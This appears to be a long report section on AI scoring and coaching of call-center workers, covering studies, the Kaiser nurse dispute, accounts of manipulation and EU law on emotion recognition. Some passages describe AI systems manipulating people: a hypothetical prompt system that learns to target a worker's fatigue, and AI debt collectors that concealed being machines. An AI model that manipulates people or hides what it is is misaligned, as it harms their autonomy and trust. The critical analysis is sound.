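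The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) summarizes research by Virginia Doellgast and Sean O'Brady. In their 2023 survey of call centers in four countries, workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. An earlier study by the same researchers linked performance monitoring with emotional exhaustion.

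Call center work is often stressful with or without constant scoring. *Making call center jobs better*, a survey of 2,100 unionized American call center workers, found high levels of emotional strain and sleep difficulties. An employer that buys monitoring software may also keep too few staff, so a comparison between workplaces can't show which of the two causes the strain.

In many surveys, "AI" also covers more than scoring. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea study finds AI introduction has worsening conditions* (2026) describes a Korean union federation's survey of 168 call-center workers. Of those workers, 60.8 percent said conditions had worsened after their workplace introduced AI. Average daily complaints from customers rose from 8.55 to 10.08, and many workers had to handle complaints about the AI systems themselves. Handling those complaints may exhaust workers whether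 or not software scores their work.

A randomized trial of coaching could separate these causes if it also measured exhaustion and kept workloads the same, but none of these studies did that. The evidence so far suggests that surface acting and monitoring are both associated with exhaustion, and that AI scoring could plausibly increase both by an unknown amount.

### Proving that a person is typing

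Workers who answer customers in writing do a newer kind of emotional labor. *Digital emotional labor* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Applied Psychology, draws on observations of service centers and interviews with workers and their managers. Chat is easier on workers in some ways, because emotions are more subdued and a worker can revise an irritated reply before she sends it or use a prewritten one. But these conveniences also make her sound like a machine, which the paper calls robotic acting. Customers then suspect they are talking to a chatbot, and she has to work to convince them she is a person. The paper calls this work rehumanization.

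The paper isn't about AI scoring, and interviews can't show how much this work tires people. But it suggests a problem for workers that the older distinction between surface and deep acting doesn't cover, since a worker can feel real sympathy and still come across as software. If her employer scores her for standard expressions of empathy, using them raises her score but makes her customers less sure they're talking to a person.

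She proves that she is human mainly by writing something a template wouldn't contain, so she needs discretion. An employer that noticed how well this worked might be tempted to score it. Some British call centers had already turned small talk into a script by giving workers targets for mentioning the weather.

### Fifteen minutes for a patient

Kaiser Permanente, a health plan and hospital group, is California's largest private employer. Nurses in its call centers advise patients and judge how urgently they need care. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that call time counts toward nurses' monthly scores, and that managers routinely criticize nurses or call them into performance meetings for spending more than 15 minutes on a call.

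Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him. She knew the call would raise her average for weeks. That is plausible for a nurse already close to the limit. A 70-minute call runs 55 minutes over a 15-minute average. If her other calls average 14.8 minutes, each one makes up 0.2 minutes, so she needs 275 of them to bring her average back to 15. At 25 calls a day, that takes eleven working days.

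Another nurse spoke to an elderly woman who was looking after her daughter and had just learned that she herself had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to comfort her but stopped because she was afraid of a lower score and a reprimand. Both nurses were officially free to stay on the line, but only the first was willing to take the risk.

The nurses describe similar pressure on clinical judgment. They say Kaiser tells them to follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice. Pa Vue lost points for repeating advice to a patient she feared might have heart trouble. She has also seen nurses get lower scores for going against the software's recommendations. Nurses used to have about ten minutes after a call to finish their notes or collect themselves, but say they now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy.

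Most of this pressure concerns speed and doesn't depend on AI that rates empathy. The nurses say Kaiser began testing such a tool in summer 2024, and they organized a petition in response. One said the tool got their work wrong and misgraded them "all the time." The test ended that November, though union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back. An undated article in the magazine of the union National Nurses United describes an older way of measuring sympathy at Kaiser. A nurse had to say "I'm sorry" a certain number of times per call, even when she was trying to find out whether a patient could breathe.

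Kaiser told The Markup that it "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" or to enforce limits on calls, and that people review what its quality tools produce. It declined to answer questions about the empathy test. Its statement is hard to reconcile with nurses' accounts of meetings about call length, and it conflicts with a memo, described by National Nurses United, in which a manager gave a nurse a verbal warning because her calls were too long. The memo may predate Kaiser's current policy. Knowing the formula behind the monthly scores would settle much of the disagreement.

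The nurses spoke as their union was preparing to negotiate a new contract, and several of them represent colleagues in disputes, so they had reasons to emphasize the worst cases. Sanchez said she hadn't seen anyone lose a job over long calls. A 2024 request for state records turned up no patient complaints about call times at Kaiser. That is weak reassurance, because patients can't complain about advice they didn't know the nurse had left out. Nurses can't tell either, since they rarely learn what happens after a call. Twenter (2026) reported in *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* that the dispute was continuing during contract talks in September.

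A manager elsewhere at Kaiser gives a much more positive account in NICE's *Case Study*, a piece of marketing about Kaiser's pharmacy call center in Northern California. Software there shows workers live gauges of their empathy, active listening, ownership and questioning. The manager, Joenil Mistal, says union representatives took part in the pilot and Kaiser wanted workers to see the software as help, not as a way to penalize them. The case study reports that nearly 95 percent of the workers actively use it, and that calls got shorter, as intended, while customer satisfaction stayed high.

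Pharmacy calls are often simpler than calls about chest pain, so the same software could suit one group of workers and not the other. But the first claimed success in the case study is a 49 percent drop within a year in "agent non-ready time," when a worker isn't available for the next call. Some of that time is probably waste, but some may be the minutes that nurses say they need after talking to someone who is dying.

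### Less pay and no complaint

AI scoring does not always demoralize workers, even when it gives them low scores and lower pay, as Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They hired 382 players of Minecraft, a video game in which people gather materials and build things, to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and paid 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

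Some players had a skilled human player as their manager, and others had an AI that applied human-written rules based on how fast a player progressed toward the pickaxe. The human managers gave the top rating 46 percent of the time and paid an average of 29 cents a round. The AI gave the top rating 1 percent of the time and paid an average of 18 cents, about 40 percent less. Players with the AI manager didn't think their treatment was less fair, and the researchers found no clear drop in their motivation.

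Players felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves. The gap mattered less to them when the AI did the rating. Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating less personally when they don't believe anyone meant it as a slight. The gap mattered again when a human manager delivered ratings with the AI's advice.

The result didn't hold for a second AI, which was trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos and paid only 11 cents a round. Its workers' sense of fairness and motivation both fell. However, the first AI could have lowered motivation as much as the second did without the experiment detecting it. The estimated change in motivation was −0.07 under the first AI (margin of error −0.20 to 0.05) and −0.14 under the second (−0.26 to −0.01).

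The experiment is evidence against the idea that workers will always resent a harsh score from a machine. But motivation is mainly something the employer wants, and a motivated worker can still be worse off. If managers had accepted the players' own ratings, average pay would have been about 28 cents a round, so the first AI's workers got 10 cents less than they thought they deserved. They may have overrated themselves, but they still earned less than people who did the same task for a human manager. Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation," in which workers accept lower pay because an AI seems impartial.

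Real call-center workers have more opportunity to notice than the players did. The players were young, 70 percent of them were men, and they worked for about 40 minutes and could not talk to one another. A worker who lives on her wages can compare this month's bonus with last month's and ask colleagues about theirs. That may be why the British union representatives described a lot of stress about scores while the players stayed calm.

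The players also kept most of their discretion. They could choose their own route to the pickaxe, and the AI scored only how far and how fast they got. A coach that scores a worker's pauses and phrases evaluates how the worker does the job, so the experiment can't show how people respond to that kind of control.

### Software on the worker's side

Employers often present call-center AI as a relief for workers. *Inside SCAN's AI-powered call center revamp*, from Becker's Payer Issues, describes an American health plan that introduced such AI partly to reduce burnout and to replace the random sampling of calls. Some researchers have tried to design software whose only purpose is to reduce burnout.

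One approach is to support workers while customers are being rude to them. Researchers have built an assistant that uses a language model to write workers encouraging messages and suggest less hostile ways to see the customer. In an evaluation of its messages, 143 customer service workers found its empathy more sincere and easier to act on than the empathy in messages written by people. Twenty workers who tried it in a simulation said it helped them avoid negative thoughts and see the customer as a person, but couldn't replace colleagues who had been through the same thing. The simulation doesn't show whether the assistant would still help after a year of angry calls.

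Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers*, looked for moments when such help might be useful. The researchers, from KAIST in South Korea and New York University, followed 18 agents at a Korean city government's call center for a month. The agents wore fitness trackers, worked beside air sensors, and had tablets on their desks that picked up their movements. They rated their stress after every call, producing more than 7,400 reports, according to NYU Tandon's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*.

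The call center's own logs predicted stress better than the sensors did. The most useful predictors included complaints, long calls and long notes about what the caller wanted. In interviews, agents said it was stressful to repeat an answer a caller wouldn't accept, or to work out a problem a caller couldn't explain. One agent listened to a caller vent for about 11 minutes until the caller felt better. An empathy gauge might have given that call an excellent score, but the agent was pretending to be happy, and the feelings she hid "really hurt."

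The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one stressful call and one that wasn't, the better general models picked out the stressful one about two times in three. If, hypothetically, 30 of every 100 calls were stressful, a model of roughly that quality might catch 19 of those 30 and wrongly flag 27 of the other 70. A worker can ignore an unnecessary private suggestion to take a deep breath, but if the same 27 mistakes go into her manager's records, she may look unable to cope.

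People also show stress in opposite ways. Seven agents said they moved less during a bad call, while others sighed, drank water or made angry gestures under the desk. Models tailored to one agent did better on average only after about 330 of that agent's calls, and for some agents they never did. In *When Feeling and Physiology Diverge*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied another emotionally demanding workplace and found that short relief exercises could affect how stressed people felt and how their bodies responded differently. A manager who saw only a worker's heart rate might conclude that a two-minute exercise had relieved stress that the worker still felt.

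Some of the benefit in the Korean call center required no prediction. Five agents said that rating their stress after each call made them more aware of it, and three said it helped them prepare for the next caller. An employer could provide this benefit by letting workers privately rate their stress on a five-point scale.

Lee and colleagues want stress predictions to go to the worker, who could tell her team that she needs a short break without revealing the prediction. Managers would see only combined figures, which could show that a certain kind of call wears everyone out or that a shift is understaffed. The researchers oppose dashboards that show managers individual workers' stress and, like Roemmich and colleagues, worry that workers would start to perform for the software too.

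The employer already owns the best data, though, and can make its own predictions from the call logs without asking anyone to wear a tracker. A manager could use these predictions, like Cogito's well-being score or even simple records, for or against a worker. One agent said that when she gets up from her seat, she is usually really stressed. Her employer could respond by giving her a few more minutes, or it could count her time away as non-ready time and try to halve it.

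Workers who expect the second response can easily protect themselves by staying in their seats and reporting that every call was fine. The employer would then have a month of reassuring stress ratings but wouldn't know which calls were hurting people.

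## When coaching becomes manipulation

A worker may stay in her seat so that software won't detect her stress, and her employer may hide things from her too, such as the real purpose of a prompt. Many people would call hiding that purpose manipulation, whereas a prompt that explains what to change and why sounds more like teaching. Philosophers and AI researchers have tried to distinguish the two, but they disagree about how much the distinction depends on whether something is hidden.

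### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it even if she tried. Persuasion, which offers her reasons to think about, and coercion, which leaves her only one reasonable option, both happen in the open. A manipulator may lie to her, but can also play on her feelings or on mental habits such as following the crowd.

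A psychiatrist who advertises on a health website is giving information to people who may want it. If software showed the same advertisement only to people it suspected of being depressed, at the hours when they felt worst, Susser and colleagues would call the targeting manipulative. They think manipulation does some harm even when it makes a person better off, because she no longer understands why she acts as she does. But they accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving her life, can justify it.

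*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on systems that might manipulate people without any designer wanting them to. It examines four features that a definition of manipulation could include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and finds difficulties with each.

An AI coach rewarded for sales has an incentive to make workers pushier. A language model can also manipulate people without such an incentive, because it can pick up manipulative phrases by imitating what people write.

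Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean only that the system can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect some goal, without assuming that it has a mind. One possible sign of intent is that the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A vendor could test for this in a simulation by making workers stop responding to praise and seeing whether the coach switches to something else. A reminder that always appears after thirty seconds would not change.

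Covertness comes in degrees, since a person may know that a system exists but not how it makes decisions or what its developers trained it to do. Harm is hard to judge because people disagree about which changes are bad.

The two accounts differ most over intention and harm. Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires an intent to influence someone and always harms that person's autonomy. Carroll and colleagues leave both points open. But they also think covertness is probably necessary, so it is hard under either account to count influence that everyone can see as manipulation.

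### Manipulation in plain sight

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation can be completely open. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his adult daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and although she can see what he is doing, she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another example, an employee openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will lose a promotion.

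Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride manipulates her only if she fails to notice. Policymakers who accept this account might also decide to teach the public to spot tricks when they could stop companies from using them.

Susser and colleagues had already considered open guilt trips. They suspect that most are failed attempts at hidden influence, and argue that a person who recognizes the pressure can take it into account when she decides. That seems right for a customer who notices a salesman's flattery and laughs at it, but it is less convincing for the daughter, who took her father's pressure into account and gave in.

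Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk later preferred to call this indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggests laziness, though many manipulators plan carefully. The father may sincerely believe that New York is dangerous. But if he used guilt because it works, without caring whether it helped his daughter understand the risks, he was manipulating her.

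Other philosophers treat manipulation as a form of pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes accounts that place it between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that hardly anyone could refuse. Nagging and emotional blackmail are typical examples, and both are easy to notice.

### Three kinds of prompt

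Suppose a worker sees an alert that reads, "The caller has asked you to repeat that twice. Try speaking more slowly." She knows where the advice comes from and can check the reason against what she heard. The alert may be wrong, perhaps because a barking dog distracted the caller, but it doesn't hide anything or exploit a weakness. Susser and colleagues would presumably call it persuasion.

Klenk's test also depends on why the vendor chose the wording. Suppose the vendor added the explanation only because it raised compliance from 50 to 60 percent, and would have used a loud beep instead if that had reached 61. The vendor doesn't care whether the worker sees the reason, so on Klenk's account it is manipulating her, even though it has given her a good reason. That is an odd conclusion about the alert she actually received, but it points to a risk, because nothing would stop the vendor from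 dropping the explanation in the next version.

A secret score tied to pay is harder to classify. If a worker doesn't know the score exists, it can't influence her decisions, although the company may treat her very unfairly by using it to cut her pay. If she knows about the score but not what raises it, she knows that her employer is pressuring her. This is closer to coercion than to hidden influence, especially if she can't afford to lose the money.

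Coaching becomes more like manipulation if the company hides the score's purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that tells users about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people toward a hidden objective. A company could label a score "empathy" and build it mostly from the phrases that lead to sales. Workers trying to be kinder would then learn to sell without having decided to. NICE's "Acknowledge Loyalty" alert is less misleading, because workers can see from the message that they are supposed to offer the rewards program.

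Prompts that adapt to one person raise the most serious concerns. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber reminded drivers who tried to log off that they were close to an earnings goal, which exploited their desire to keep making progress toward it. They add that such practices don't always manipulate people, since many drivers probably understand what Uber is doing. A driver would have much more trouble recognizing a reminder that software had tailored to her alone.

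Suppose a call center uses software to get a tired worker to take one more call before her break. The software tests three messages. She agrees 40 percent of the time when it shows her that eleven people are waiting, 55 percent when it shows her that her teammates are all still on calls, and 60 percent when it shows her that she is one call away from her best day this month. The third message works 75 percent of the time in the last hour of her shift, so the software uses that message and saves it for the last hour. Every message is true, and no manager knows how the software chose the one it uses.

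On Klenk's account, this is manipulation if the people who set up the search didn't care whether the winning message gave her a reason. It also has most of the features that Carroll and colleagues examine, since the software is rewarded for changing her behavior, adapts to her responses, and works in a way she can't see. Whether it is manipulation on the hidden-influence account is less clear, because no one intended to exploit her tiredness. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* discusses a similar algorithm and suggests that its influence could count as manipulative if the designer didn't take enough care to prevent this. That seems reasonable here, because a vendor that lets software search for whatever gets people to agree can foresee that it will find some of their weak points.

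Adapting to a person isn't wrong in itself. Good teachers often do it, and Luo and colleagues did it when they gave the weakest salespeople less feedback. But the software in the example timed its message for when the worker was least able to refuse.

Employers may also be tempted to hide that feedback comes from an AI. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a field experiment with employees, found that disclosing the AI source had a negative effect, especially on newer employees. The paper suggests that companies could use AI to give feedback to veterans and human managers to give it to novices. A less scrupulous company could have managers present the AI's feedback as their own. Workers then wouldn't know how much to trust the feedback or whom to ask about a mistake, even though it might be just as good.

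### Consent when the job is at stake

Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't agree is being coerced. At work, it is hard to tell whether agreement is meaningful. A new employee who would lose her job by refusing AI coaching may sign the consent form mainly because she needs the job.

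Not every condition of employment is coercive. A call center can reasonably require politeness, and an applicant who hates being polite to strangers can look for other work if she has other options. But she can accept a duty to be polite without agreeing to let software identify which of her worries make her work faster. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the philosopher Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. Most workers expect their employers to give them instructions but not to exploit their insecurities.

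Employers can also pressure workers without threatening to fire them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* quotes a medical example in which a patient isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, but the doctor's authority makes it awkward. The ethicists who proposed the example count this as manipulation. A supervisor uses her authority in much the same way when she tells her team that the prompts are optional but that she'd be disappointed if anyone turned them off.

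On one account, pressure becomes coercion when no one could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. Whether pressure reaches that point depends partly on the worker's circumstances. A worker with savings may be able to give up £160 a month to avoid software she dislikes, but a colleague who is behind on her rent can't, so the colleague has no real choice even though both get the same form.

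An employer can learn more from what happens to workers who refuse than from a consent form. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, ignoring the AI's suggestions was an ordinary part of the job. If none of 200 workers has ever turned off prompts that they could turn off, they may all like the prompts, or they may have seen a coworker punished for complaining.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users of recommender systems in advance how they want the system to affect them, and asking again later whether they approve of how they have changed. An employer could do the same with anonymous surveys. The later answers would be weaker evidence if months of prompts had changed what workers wanted.

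### What the customer hears

Customers have even less say than workers. A lawyer at 8x8, a company that sells call-center software, writes that the usual notice about recording calls for quality assurance was accurate when a supervisor listened to a few of them. Software may now transcribe and score what the customer says, but the notice hasn't changed, so a caller who stays on the line has hardly agreed to this use of the recording.

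Suppose a worker's empathy gauge drops and she says, "I'm so sorry, that must be awful," without feeling sorry. Carroll and colleagues describe deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. She hasn't deceived the caller if he takes her to mean that she will treat his problem as serious, and she does, but he is wrong if he thinks his story has moved her. Most callers probably expect some surface acting and know that companies pay people to be polite.

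Philosophers disagree about this kind of politeness too. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion, which rule out appeals to emotions that the speaker doesn't share. A good deal of customer service would fail that standard. Shlomo Cohen, by contrast, counts many of the small ways people put each other at ease as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad.

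But the prompt makes a difference. A worker who says she is sorry without being told to has at least noticed that something is wrong. If she says it because a gauge dropped, the caller may think she is following his story when she has lost track of it, so he may not repeat the date his payment went missing.

The purpose of the warmth also matters. A worker who comforts a frightened caller often isn't trying to affect any decision, so the hidden-influence account hardly applies. Klenk's account covers feelings as well as decisions, but the worker can comfort the caller by giving him a reason to feel less foolish, such as that many people find the form confusing. She might also calm him so he can find his account number and she can fix the problem, which they both want.

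Warmth is more troubling when it is meant to produce a sale, because the worker's sympathy isn't a reason to buy anything. A caller who agrees to an extra service because the worker was kind may be trying to thank her, and he will still be paying for it after he has forgotten the conversation. He can decide on better grounds if she also explains honestly what the service does and who doesn't need it, but a score that counts only sympathy and sales gives her no reason to do so.

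### Anger on instruction

Companies can also use emotions to put pressure on people. The bill collectors Hochschild studied had to sound angry at debtors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, Fang, Chang and colleagues tested whether AI could do such work. They ran two randomized field experiments with a loan collection firm, comparing human collectors with AI agents that didn't reveal they were AI. The AI agents displayed the required emotions, positive and negative, more accurately than the human collectors did.

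The results depended on whether the required emotion suited the borrower. When the instructions were to be positive toward borrowers who were slightly late and negative toward those who had repeatedly delayed payment, the AI collected 49 to 94 percent more than human workers. When the emotions were unsuitable, it did worse than people because it kept following the instructions.

Human collectors had displayed the required emotions less accurately than the AI, and in those cases this helped. Fang and colleagues don't attribute this to kindness, but a person who hears that a borrower has just lost his job can stop sounding angry, even if the manual calls for anger. An employer that scores workers on how closely they match a required emotion is asking them to be more like the AI. If the employer has chosen the wrong emotion, its workers also lose the ability to correct that mistake.

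Under the hidden-influence account, the undisclosed AI would probably count as manipulative if it worked by exploiting borrowers' fear or shame. They had no easy way to know they were talking to a machine, and they might respond differently to anger they knew was synthetic. But the experiments compared AI with people, so they don't show how much of the extra money came from concealment. *AI in Debt Collection* (2026) describes consumers who want both emotional intelligence and transparency when they deal with their finances. Undisclosed AI lacks that transparency, even if it is emotionally intelligent.

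By contrast, Choi, Huang and colleagues found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* that AI was substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to repay. Switching to human callers six days after a missed payment closed much of the gap. Even so, a year later, borrowers first called by AI had repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments. The two sets of results may differ because of the software or the instructions, so neither establishes how much pressure AI can put on borrowers in general.

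### Bereaved callers at the Co-op

Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score calls with clients, who are often bereaved, reportedly in part to help staff sell more. The dispute at the firm involves the system's influence on both workers and customers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report, the firm introduced the system for dozens of staff in the late summer or autumn of 2026. One worker said it can monitor them for several hours a day.

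The worker told the Guardian that the system creates distrust and called it "the thin end of the wedge." The company rejects the description of it as oppressive and dystopian. Rose (2026) reports in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* that a spokesman said reviewing every conversation helps the firm keep its standards consistent, coach its staff better and meet its obligations to the solicitors' regulator. He described the system as a way of "ensuring empathy remains at the heart of the support we provide." The company has also called the AI "a key aspect of our quality assurance processes," according to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026).

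The company adds that it has received no formal complaints about the system and that staff didn't mention it negatively in a recent survey. This is some evidence that the anonymous worker doesn't speak for everyone. But the system was only a couple of months old, and people may hesitate to complain formally about software that their managers use to assess them. In the reply Rose quotes, the spokesman discusses empathy and standards but not sales.

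The staff know that the AI listens to them, so its influence isn't hidden in the most obvious sense. Whether it manipulates them depends on how much they know about the criteria and what managers do with the scores. A worker learns something useful if she can see that she failed to explain a fee and can listen to the call again, but a score of 64 percent alone gives her a reason to worry and little to learn from.

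The risk to clients may be greater. Suppose a widow calls about an estate so simple that she could probably handle it herself. A worker could tell her so and say what the firm would charge if she preferred help. Or the worker could tell her gently that nobody should have to face paperwork alone at a time like this. The second answer uses her grief to sell a service without telling her whether she needs it, much like the advertisement shown to depressed people at their worst hours. This is true even though the answer is kind and she may well want the help.

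The company may reward the first answer. Checking whether staff describe the cheaper options would protect clients, and software that reviews every call could enforce this better than a supervisor who hears a few. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing its sales criteria and saying whether workers lose marks for telling clients they don't need to pay.

### Room to disagree

Susser and colleagues think people need to know who is manipulating them, how and why, not just that it is happening. A company that wants its coaching to count as teaching should therefore tell workers who chose a prompt and what it is meant to achieve, including any effect on sales. The prompt should also work by helping the worker understand something about the call, and she should be able to reject it without risking her pay or her job.

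Teaching can succeed even when the learner disagrees. A worker may understand why the software told her to speak but stay silent because the caller is crying. If she explains this, a good trainer will accept that she has learned when to ignore the advice, while a system that counts only compliance will record a failure.

To check whether coaching manipulates customers, a company could ask whether a worker would be comfortable telling a caller why she sounded warm. She could easily say that she slowed down because he sounded upset, but it would be much harder to admit that she sounded sad because sounding sad sells more wills.

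Even with these conditions, the accounts conflict in some cases. If an alert openly tells a worker that her teammates are suffering because of her long calls, it would be at most a failed attempt at manipulation under the hidden-influence account. Klenk would call it manipulation if the company chose guilt only because it works, and so would many people who define manipulation as pressure. When software learns by itself to send a message at the end of a shift, Klenk's account applies more easily than one that requires someone to have intended the influence.

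They also disagree about hidden influence that helps the person. Suppose a worker has always wanted to be more patient, and her employer's software makes her more patient through small, carefully timed cues that she never notices. Susser and colleagues would say that the employer has manipulated her and done her some harm, even though she got what she wanted. Under Carroll and colleagues' framework, the answer depends on whether the definition of manipulation requires harm and on what counts as harm. Klenk would probably call it manipulation too, but suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children, though an adult worker might object to that comparison.

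## Who sets the target and who can challenge the score

A worker has less reason to fear manipulation by an AI coach if she can find out what it rewards and get it overruled when it is wrong. Whether she can depends mostly on where she works, what kind of contract she has and whether a union represents her.

Suppose a call-center agent's empathy score falls from 80 to 65 in a month. She loses €80 of her bonus, and nobody tells her why. She may have been short with callers, but it's also possible that the vendor updated its model, the software made errors because of her accent, or her employer moved her to the complaints line. To find out, she needs to see her data and the criteria. If the score is wrong, she needs someone with the authority to correct it. If it is accurate but rewards the wrong thing, she needs a say in choosing the criteria, or a way to refuse the scoring. The law helps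 workers much more with seeing and correcting their scores than with choosing the criteria or refusing to be scored.

### Europe's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has prohibited companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Where the ban applies, workers don't have to refuse the technology themselves, and an employer can't avoid the ban by having them sign a consent form. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. According to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025), the European Commission's original 2021 proposal didn't include the ban.

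The article itself doesn't mention voices or faces, but the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioral characteristics. The Commission reads the ban this way to match the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Voices, facial expressions and posture count as biometric data. So does the way someone types, which could matter to agents who answer chats. What someone writes doesn't count, and the Commission gives the example of software that judges the tone of an article.

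The legality of the agent's score may therefore depend on what the software analyzed. The ban probably applies if it used her pitch and pauses to conclude that she was impatient, but probably not if it searched a transcript for words acknowledging the caller's problem. Speech recognition discards pitch and loudness, so a transcript is much closer to the Commission's example of text than to its examples of biometric data, though a lawyer could object that a transcript, unlike an article, begins as a recording of her voice.

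Some newer models process the audio recording directly, so they may respond to the agent's tone even when the employer has asked only about her words. She should first ask whether the scoring model receives audio.

Software can legally measure some features of a voice. The Commission doesn't treat detecting a smile or a raised voice as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A gauge that reports 190 words a minute is probably legal, but one that labels that speed "impatient" probably isn't. The Commission also warns companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. An empathy score based on tone is harder to classify, because a vendor could argue that it rates how caring the agent sounds, not what the agent feels. The Commission's broad reading of "emotions" counts against that argument, but its call-center example is about anger, not empathy.

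Text can reveal as much as voice about how people feel, though the ban treats the two differently. In the study of 934 people who recorded themselves on their phones, the strongest clues to their feelings came from the words they chose. An employer that switches from audio to transcripts might comply with the ban and learn just as much about its workers' moods.

### Training, stress and angry callers

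As an example of what the Act prohibits, the Commission describes a call center that uses webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions. It allows emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach those responsible for human resources and the system doesn't affect the employment relationship, including the worker's assessment or promotion.

That condition would permit an agent to practice with software that tells her she sounds irritated, but not a voice-based score that costs her €80. A trainer who also writes her annual review would struggle to meet it, since he can't easily forget what he saw on the dashboard.

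The Act allows exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so a court could reject the training exception. The Commission formally adopted its guidelines in July 2025, but they are not binding and may change with experience, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, also lists emotion tracking in call centers as an example of a banned practice in *Prohibited practices*, but it assesses systems case by case.

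The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. According to the Commission, they do not cover general monitoring of stress, or even software meant to detect burnout or depression at work. Cogito's well-being score would therefore be hard to defend in Europe if it relied on the worker's voice. An employer may monitor stress where it creates a specific danger, such as around hazardous machinery, but may not use the results to judge performance.

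Callers get less protection than employees. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't ban all emotion recognition. A call center may use software to infer from a caller's voice that he is angry, which the Commission suggests could help employees cope with him. But an employer could also count the inferred anger against the agent who took the call. The ban doesn't clearly prevent this, because the software analyzes the caller's voice rather than the agent's.

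A separate ban covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A message that persuades a tired worker to take one more call would rarely fall under the ban.

### What she can see and correct now

If the agent's score came from a transcript, she would have to rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, including recordings and scores, and the employer normally has a month to respond. She can also have inaccurate data corrected, which works well if the transcript contains words she didn't say, but less well if it is accurate and she disputes the judgment that her reply lacked empathy.

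When a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is based solely on automated processing, the GDPR also lets her give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, an employer might not escape the rule by having a manager approve every bonus that the software calculates. The agent would still have to show that losing €80 affects her significantly, which would be easier if she lost it every month.

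She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In 2025 the court held that a company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula. It has to explain, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data, and one acceptable way is to show how different data would have changed the result. The employer might tell the agent that her score would have been 78 if she had asked callers to repeat themselves only as often as she did the month before. She could then point out that she had to ask more often because her headset was faulty.

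None of this gives her a say in whether asking callers to repeat themselves should count as a lack of empathy. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that a system can satisfy data protection rules while imposing unreasonable targets and excessive pressure. Her employer could follow those rules and still require a score of 90.

### Duties postponed to 2027

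The AI Act has further rules for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. These rules don't depend on biometric data, so they would cover most AI that scores transcripts. The vendor has to manage risks, document the system, and test its accuracy. The employer has to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system.

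If a decision based on the system's output significantly harms the agent, she can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the part the AI played and the main reasons for the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this rule applies even when a human made the final decision.

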